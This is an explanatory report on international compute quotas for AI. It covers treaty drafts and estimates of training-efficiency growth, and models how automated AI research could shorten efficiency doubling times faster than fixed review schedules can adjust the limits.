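# Shortening Compute Quota Reviews if AI Automates Algorithmic Research

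## Compute quotas and why they need review

A compute quota limits how much computing power a state or company may use for artificial intelligence in a given period, such as a year. It is one of several proposals to slow or steer AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so a government that caps computation hopes to cap capability as well. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a quota becomes less restrictive over time even if everyone complies with it. How often it needs revising depends on how fast the methods improve, and that pace could change abruptly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI and made years of progress in months.

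### What the limit counts

"Compute" means computing power, either the hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. Engineers measure the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. People write these large numbers as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. One H100, the Nvidia chip that treaty drafters use as a yardstick, performs just under 10^15 operations a second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. It calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP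 thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

Developers use compute for training, the long calculation that sets a model's internal parameters, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. One request takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model answers so many that inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

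Most proposals for international limits apply to individual training runs. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which governments ban or monitor a single run. A compute quota caps the total computation a state or firm does with its chips. A company under a training threshold can do as many smaller runs as it can afford and serve any number of customers, while a company under a quota has to divide its compute among these uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, describes this tradeoff. Serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research all draw on the same chips, so compute used for one is unavailable to the others. However, a quota alone doesn't stop a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous run.

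Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in training methods through inference alone. Unlike a training threshold, a quota on total compute use would cover that inference.

The closest recent proposal to a compute quota is a domestic rule described in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). American AI companies would spend at least, for example, 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for building stronger models. Because these limits are shares, a company that doubled its chips could also double the compute it uses to build stronger models, which an absolute quota would prevent.

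### How a fixed limit loosens

Training efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as researchers improve algorithms and data. If efficiency rises tenfold, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25. A state with a quota of 10^27 FLOP a year could then train a hundred models with that capability each year instead of ten, even though its quota is unchanged. To restore the original restriction, the parties would have to cut the quota to 10^26 FLOP a year. The efficiency drift is the factor by which efficiency has risen since the parties last set the limit, which is ten in this example.

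The same gain affects a training threshold more abruptly. Suppose the parties ban runs above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the capability initially needs about 3.3 times that much. Once efficiency has risen by that factor, a single legal run is enough, and the threshold no longer stops anyone from training the model, even a thousand times over. A threshold therefore works fully until that point, whereas a quota weakens from the first day, unless it is smaller than one dangerous run, in which case it also works as a threshold. If a review comes slightly late, a generous quota becomes a little less effective, but a threshold may lose none or all of its effect, depending on the margin the negotiators left. Nearly all the drafts deal with thresholds. What they imply about the size of the drift also applies to quotas, but what they imply about when the limit fails does not.

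The size of the drift is disputed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. He writes that developers at monitored sites could then train a dangerous model below the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Small, unmonitored clusters of chips would also eventually be enough to train such a model. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, he thinks governance through compute would probably become infeasible.

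Hardware growth also weakens an agreement. Gan models a pause in which neither country advances its AI but both keep adding chips, so that compute doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. A country six months behind the halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years in. Gan took the main inputs from a published scenario or assumed them, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures. A quota on chips would stop this growth, but a quota only on FLOP used would not, because a government could still use its idle chips to break out of the agreement.

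### The limits that drafts propose

No international compute quota is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and notes that they depend on tools, such as reliable on-chip compute metering, that are not yet good enough for governance. Domestic laws are further along but have milder aims. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may still build such models, but they must test them, mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order.

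For bans, the only examples are drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements and found that four of them give a numerical compute limit. All four are from 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

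| Draft | Ban on a training run above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

None of these is a quota. The speed caps come closest because they also limit how much computation hardware can do in a given period. Hardware capped at 10^19 FLOP per second, for example, can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

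The highest proposed ban is a thousand times the lowest, and real models fall in between. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, GPT-4 being the first. MIRI's own ban would fall a little below DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the ban's limit would cost around a million dollars. Drafters have not lowered their limits over time, even though more efficient training would by itself call for lower ones. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban at 10^24 and regulation from 10^21, and wrote into the treaty that dangerous AI would need less compute over time. The plan he and his colleagues published two years later has a ban a thousand times higher. Where to set the first limit is a judgement about where danger begins, and MIRI's staff say nobody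 knows where that is.

The MIRI draft is a full treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the two leading powers, would decide by consensus, so either could block a measure. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the technical limits, which any Council member could veto. Its Director-General could also change some limits alone for thirty days if delay would endanger security. States would ban training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. For runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 and the Strict Threshold, developers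 would have to submit their code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Why compute and not capability

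The danger lies in what a model can do, and MIRI's staff say they would ideally prefer a limit on capability. But developers learn a model's capabilities only after they have trained it, and by then a limit may come too late. Barnett explains that a finished model is hard to contain because a single cluster of a few GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, can run it, even though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000. The files of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, and anyone can copy them. A state that had deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove this to a rival.

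Compute avoids the problem because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and an inspector with access to the chips can check it independently. It is also a simple quantity, so two hostile governments have some hope of agreeing on it. And because the largest runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, a limit on them does not affect universities, small firms and hobbyists.

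Training compute is only a loose proxy for how capable or dangerous a model is. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many techniques developers apply after the main training run improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and that some are equivalent to more than twenty times. Capabilities can also improve in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 scored almost nothing on a test of arithmetic, while later ones performed well above chance from about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way testers score the answers. Specialised models, such as those for designing molecules, may also be dangerous even when they use too little compute for any practical limit to cover them.

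Even the method for counting compute is unsettled. Usual estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, the stage that gives a model its general knowledge. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Under the MIRI draft, a developer counts the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format the run used, whichever is higher. Two honest states could therefore report different figures for the same run. A quota would make this worse, because the parties would also have to agree on how to count inference and experiments.

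The law article concludes that governments should use a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and should include a way to update it. That advice suits European-style rules, where a wrong number means that officials examine too many models or too few. A ban or a quota depends much more on the number being right, because no second test follows it.

### Who revises the number, and when

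Lowering a training threshold makes it harder to enforce, because smaller and less visible sites become able to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a hidden data centre could be before inspectors could no longer find it. Satellites can reliably identify facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. If the operator is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A quota need not shrink to the scale of these small sites, but an uncounted hidden cluster becomes ten times as useful after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

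The schemes differ in who revises them. Under Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and a proposed agency would adjust it. In the MIRI draft, the Technical Body may update the thresholds as needed, subject to the Council's veto, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's figure by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without the full legislative process. The AI Futures Project would have the American government measure the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies keep in-house, and adjust the compute shares to match.

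All of these arrangements take time, because somebody has to notice the drift, the parties have to agree on its size, and the new limit has to take effect. If efficiency doubled every few years, an annual meeting would be enough. But if AI systems found better training methods themselves, the parties might have much less time. This raises the questions of who should revise the quota, how often, and what should apply in the meantime if methods improve faster than the parties can meet.

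## How automated research could speed up training-efficiency gains

The faster training efficiency rises, the sooner a compute quota goes out of date. Published estimates of the annual gain vary widely, from about 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to sixtyfold. The efficiency doubling time, in which the compute needed for a given capability halves, is therefore about 21 months at the low end and two months at the high end. These estimates cover years in which people did most of the research. If AI systems took over the work, the gains could come much faster, or they could speed up for a while and then meet limits that extra researchers cannot remove.

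### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published by the British government, gives a range of two- to sixfold and estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. An absolute quota would stop most of that growth in compute and leave better methods as the main source of progress.

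In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods raise training efficiency about sixfold a year. They placed models on a single capability scale and compared models that developers had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, which shows how much capability extra compute adds by itself. They attributed the remaining improvement, 0.297 units of capability a year, to better methods. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. This is the rate among the most capable models. Among the models with the best methods, whatever their size, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range from three- to fortyfold.

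MIRI's much higher figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. For each level of capability, its researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a sixteenfold gain a year. A weighted average gives sixtyfold, but the researcher chose the weights by judgement. He forecast a gain of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between twofold and two-hundredfold.

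The gap between threefold and sixtyfold comes partly from what the studies include. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while MIRI's also counts post-training, the later stage when developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. Some of the gap may also be error. A commenter on the forum version of MIRI's post objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that test questions leak into training data, which would make recent models look better than they are. The author replied that gains were still 16- to 26-fold a year at some capability levels that did not include the most doubtful models. Developers also publish little about the compute behind recent models, so every estimate since 2024 uses outsiders' guesses.

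Epoch AI, the research institute whose compute data MIRI used, warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that better training data, rather than cleverer algorithms, may account for most of the efficiency gain.

Efficiency gains also depend on the scale of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a series of well-known innovations on small models. Together these cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with an earlier historical estimate of 22,000 over a decade. Many of these innovations help only when the run is large. A single change, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023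 levels of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the annual gains as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Efficiency doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, small scale | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, frontier scale | 2.5× | 9 months |
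| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6× | 4.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods | 9× | 3.8 months |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 3 months |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted mean | 60× | 2 months |

Which row a government should use depends on the purpose of the quota. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure if the quota is meant to keep an existing capability out of reach, while the sixfold rate is a closer guide if it is meant to slow the leading developers. A strict quota would also confine researchers to small runs, and the small-scale rows show that many past improvements did little at that scale.

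### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how automation could change these rates. The 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research. AI systems already write most of the code at such companies. As AI systems take over more of the research, they add to the workforce that designs the next generation of systems, which then adds even more to that workforce.

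AI could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to leading companies that now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on research tasks that take a person up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens per attempt. That implies 20 million researcher-days of work each day, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

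More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, measured by its efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour, and doubling it multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas run out. The larger β is, the more labour the next improvement of a given percentage takes.

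While people do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on A. If AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues assume that the same holds when better training methods produce smarter researchers instead of more of them, and they call that assumption potentially questionable. With E proportional to A, the percentage growth rate of A becomes

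(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, and the boundary is r = 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values for λ and β from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r for three subfields of AI research from their past progress. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from the current efficiency doubling time of about 4.5 months, so the second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. Nine doublings take about 17 months in all and raise efficiency 512-fold. By then progress is ten times as fast as today, and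 a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If the same series continued without end, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen, because some problems have to be solved in order and chips run only so fast. Economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, so the later doublings extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The calculation may also understate early gains, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump that the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers might cause.

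The result also depends heavily on the two exponents. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90% credible intervals, the ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three reach well below 1. A λ of 1.40 is surprising, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

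A modestly lower λ reverses the result. With λ = 0.80 and β unchanged, r is 0.79 and each doubling takes about 16% longer than the one before. The first still takes 4.5 months, but the fourth takes seven months and the tenth almost 17. Efficiency keeps rising, but after about two and a half years its growth rate has halved, even though AI systems do all the research.

In this model, a compute quota affects the constant c by limiting how many automated researchers can run. With λ = 1.40, halving their compute cuts the pace to 38% of what it would have been. The first doubling then takes about 12 months, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after almost four years. Each doubling still takes 76% as long as the last, so the quota slows progress but doesn't change whether it accelerates.

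### What could hold the loop back

The calculation leaves out compute for experiments, which use the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra labour makes up for scarce compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can compensate for fewer chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, progress depends on how many experiments the chips allow.

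Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured research compute in raw operations, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, so labour could easily substitute for compute. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, or no substitution. The estimates differ because the compute needed for a frontier-sized experiment grew faster than chip prices fell.

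The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different Epoch AI estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both results could be wrong if the ratio changed over time.

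If researchers need experiments near the frontier scale, a cap on total compute would also slow the discoveries that make the cap obsolete, so the parties could review it less often. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, a cap would do little to stop automated researchers from finding better methods.

Time is another constraint, because a frontier training run can last three months or more, while efficiency in the model above doubles every two weeks by the end. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines this gap using the "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Economists' equations treat improvement as continuous, but Ord models it as a series of steps that each take time. He shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, however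 large the gain per step.

He thinks generation time probably has a floor. Improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, takes seconds, but the gains would run out if the model itself stayed the same, and improving pre-training takes months. With a floor, progress would speed up while automation shortened the steps, then settle into a faster but steady exponential until it approached some ceiling.

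Progress can still be fast when each step takes a long time. A three-month step that improves efficiency 64-fold gives an average doubling time of two weeks. For a quota, this would mean months of little drift, then a large drift when a new training method succeeds. Developers can also work around long runs by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training lets them reach the same capability in a shorter run. Nobody has measured how much these workarounds speed up progress.

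AI may also be much better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a "growth spurt". Suppose that training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, total compute would only halve. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage. Gains are also limited when a method is already near its ceiling. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, as in making inference more efficient, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

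Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. If Epoch AI is right that better data explains most of the past efficiency gains, a shortage would lower the rates in the table. Developers increasingly use synthetic data and tasks that a computer can check, and AI research suits this approach because a system can test a change and immediately check whether it worked.

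The objection most relevant to quotas is that the estimates of r come from years in which compute grew fast, so they may credit better methods with gains that depended on bigger runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a method improves capability only if the developer also has enough compute to use it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop improving too, however good the methods became. Since a quota is meant to hold compute down, r under a quota could be lower than the historical figures. On the other hand, developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a quota, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work with less compute.

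Estimates of r could be too low for several reasons. Most ignore improvements made after pre-training. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although an outstanding researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. The estimates are also based on training efficiency, while the size of an automated workforce depends on inference efficiency. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of the drop comes from better chips.

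### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback loop between AI and research is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without extra people or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how much efficiency rises when research effort grows, how much research effort rises when AI improves, and how much AI improves when efficiency rises. They set the first at 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, and estimate the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

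Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per index point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which compounds to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that acceleration does not yet sustain itself. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising.

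The conclusion is sensitive to the efficiency rate. Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold estimate from the 2024 study. With the sixfold rate and everything else unchanged, the requirement falls from 15% to about 9%, which matches their estimate of the actual figure. Research inputs have probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

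*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds the same dependence in a different way. It models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to take on new tasks quickly and also to do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks and does less of each.

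Tadepalli calculates a return of 3.45 for capability progress (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency progress (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), with 1 again as the boundary. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. It followed in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% applies only if neither limits progress.

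The parties to a quota need to know how fast training efficiency is improving to work out how far the limit has drifted. With better measurements, they could work out how much to cut the quota and how likely the drift is to speed up.

The timing of full automation and its effects are both uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete several-month research projects by mid-2028. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published forecasts of whether growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 8%.

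### Three scenarios

Three scenarios fit this evidence. In the steady scenario, AI keeps helping researchers, but training efficiency still doubles every 4.5 months. This scenario best describes the present. Because ideas get harder to find, even this constant rate may already depend on AI doing more of the work each year.

The second scenario is a one-off speed-up that fades. Automation triples the pace at the start, so the first doubling takes 1.5 months. Each later doubling takes 16% longer than the one before, as in the case with λ = 0.80. The tripling is an assumption taken from the question METR asked its forecasters. The pace falls back to today's after about 19 months, when efficiency has risen about 190-fold, compared with 19-fold if today's pace had continued throughout.

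In the third, acceleration compounds. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Ord's minimum generation time would eventually turn this into fast but steady exponential growth.

| Scenario | First doubling | Each later doubling | Rise in efficiency after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 4.5 months | Same length | 6× |
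| One-off speed-up that fades | 1.5 months | 16% longer | 48× |
| Compounding acceleration | 4.5 months | 24% shorter | 13× |

With these figures, a large one-off jump would weaken a quota more than compounding acceleration for about the first 16 months, but compounding acceleration is more dangerous in the long run. An observer who saw efficiency rising much faster than before could not yet tell which was under way. All three scenarios take their starting pace from years in which compute grew quickly, so each might begin more slowly under a quota that held compute flat.

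## Whether a fixed review schedule can keep pace

The simplest way to keep a compute quota current is to revise it on dates agreed in advance, such as the first day of every quarter. This works as long as the review interval plus the decision lag is shorter than the time efficiency drift takes to become intolerable. At today's pace, a few meetings a year could be enough. If automated AI research kept shortening the efficiency doubling time, the decision lag alone would eventually be too long, and adding meetings would no longer help.

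### Drift between reviews

Suppose that training efficiency rises by a factor g every year and that the parties meet every T years. At each meeting they measure efficiency and set a quota to match, and the new quota takes effect L years later. It stays in force until the next one replaces it, T + L years after the measurement behind it. By then the drift has reached its peak:

peak drift = g^(T + L)

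Chan and colleagues start from an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months, or a 6.3-fold gain a year. With quarterly reviews and a one-month lag, T + L is a third of a year, so drift peaks at 6.3^(1/3), or 1.85. A state with enough quota for ten models of a given capability a year could by then train them at a rate of 18 a year. Drift never returns to 1, because efficiency keeps rising during the month between the measurement and the new quota taking effect. Each new quota is therefore already 17% too loose on its first day.

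A month of lag and a month of interval raise peak drift equally. The lag raises average drift more because it affects every day of the cycle, while the interval's contribution builds up gradually. With lag L and interval T, drift averages g^(L + T/2) on a logarithmic scale, so cutting the lag by one month lowers this average as much as cutting the interval by two months.

To keep drift within a factor of D, the parties need T + L to be at most log D / log g. If they tolerate a doubling, this limit is the efficiency doubling time. The table gives the longest interval that meets the doubling limit, and its last column does the same for a tenfold tolerance.

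| Efficiency gain per year | Twofold drift, no lag | Twofold drift, one-month lag | Twofold drift, three-month lag | Tenfold drift, no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 6.6 months | 4.6 months | 25 months |
| 6.3× | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.5 months | 15 months |
| 16× | 3 months | 2 months | impossible | 10 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 1 month | impossible | 6.8 months |
| 6.3× pace, sped up tenfold | 2 weeks | impossible | impossible | 6.5 weeks |

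The last row shows the pace that Chan and colleagues' calculation reaches after about 17 months. A full year at that pace would multiply efficiency by about a hundred million, which nobody expects, but a few weeks would be enough to make quarterly reviews too slow.

The same arithmetic applies to a training threshold if D is the safety margin, the factor between the threshold and the compute that a dangerous model needs on the day of the measurement. A threshold with a tenfold margin could go 15 months between reviews at today's pace.

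Existing drafts space reviews much further apart than the intervals in the twofold columns. If the parties met only once a year, the minimum in Miotti's 2023 treaty, drift would reach 3-fold to 60-fold with no lag and 5-fold to 465-fold with a six-month lag. With a conference every three years, as in the MIRI draft, drift would reach about 250-fold at the 6.3-fold annual rate if the Technical Body changed nothing in between.

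Negotiators would also have to choose a schedule without knowing g. MIRI's forecast for catch-up progress has an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold a year, which would make the longest interval anywhere from 12 months to seven weeks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year, averaged over three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, or a six-month interval, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, or less than three months. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

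The longest interval between reviews depends on the logarithm of the annual rate g, so an error in g changes the interval proportionally less. Epoch AI warns that some estimates could be off by nearly a factor of ten, but if the true rate were 63-fold instead of 6.3-fold, the longest interval would shrink only from 4.5 months to two. Frequent reviews also limit the damage from a wrong guess. If efficiency turned out to be rising 60-fold a year, parties who met every 4.5 months would face a 4.6-fold drift between reviews, and parties who met annually would face a 60-fold drift.

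### When the doublings get shorter

All of this assumes that efficiency doubles at a steady pace. In the compounding scenario, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is faster, until the seventh takes 0.87 months. The seventh doubling begins about 15 months in, when efficiency has risen 64-fold.

From then on, a body with a one-month lag cannot keep drift under twofold however often it meets. Even if it measured efficiency and voted every day, each quota would be a month out of date when it took effect, and efficiency would have more than doubled in that month. In the formula, T is close to zero, but g^L is still above 2.

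Other lags reach the same limit at different times:

| Decision lag | First doubling shorter than the lag | When that doubling begins | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | First | At the start | None |
| 3 months | Third | 8 months | 4× |
| 1 month | Seventh | 15 months | 64× |
| 2 weeks | Tenth | 17 months | 512× |

Speeding up procedures has diminishing returns. Cutting the lag from three months to one postpones the failure by about seven months, but cutting it further to two weeks adds only two more months.

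The parties could instead hold one review per doubling, so that they meet more often as progress speeds up. In the compounding scenario they would meet six times in the first 15 months and three more times in the next two months. But this schedule fails at the same point, because from the seventh doubling on, efficiency doubles in less time than a decision takes, and each review falls due before the previous quota has taken effect. The quota they set at the start of the seventh doubling would be 2.3 times too loose when it took effect, and the next two would be 3.1 and 5.2 times too loose. The parties could aim each quota at the efficiency they expected on the day it took effect, but they would have to forecast a pace that changed from week to week.

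Ord expects the generation time to stop shrinking at some minimum. A fixed review schedule could then keep pace only if the gain per generation also stopped growing. Otherwise, the doubling time could still become shorter than the decision lag.

The parties also need time to notice that the pace has changed, and the decision lag starts only after that. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, then measured how long a statistical method took to detect the bend in the trend. With moderate noise in the scores, it took two to three months. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level they tried as at the lowest. When they simulated a steady trend, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

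If efficiency gains sped up in step with capability, the doubling time would fall from 4.5 months to 2.25, and efficiency would rise 1.9- to 2.5-fold in the two to three months needed to detect the change. Detection could take longer under a strict quota, because developers would probably train fewer large models, leaving less data to test. When Ho, Denain and colleagues ran the method on real scores, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration beginning in spring 2024, just short of the twofold change they counted as a detection.

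### What fixed dates are good for

Central banks have faced a similar choice between a fixed calendar and the freedom to act at any time. Before late 2000, the Bank of Canada could in principle change its interest rate on any business day (Bank of Canada, *A New System of Fixed Dates for Announcing Changes*, 2000). It then moved to eight announcement dates a year, which it expected to reduce uncertainty in financial markets about when rates might change (Bank of Canada, 2000). *An Evaluation of Fixed Announcement Dates* (Parent, Munro and Parker, 2003) lists three further aims: directing attention to the Canadian economy instead of the American one, emphasising the medium term, and making decisions more transparent.

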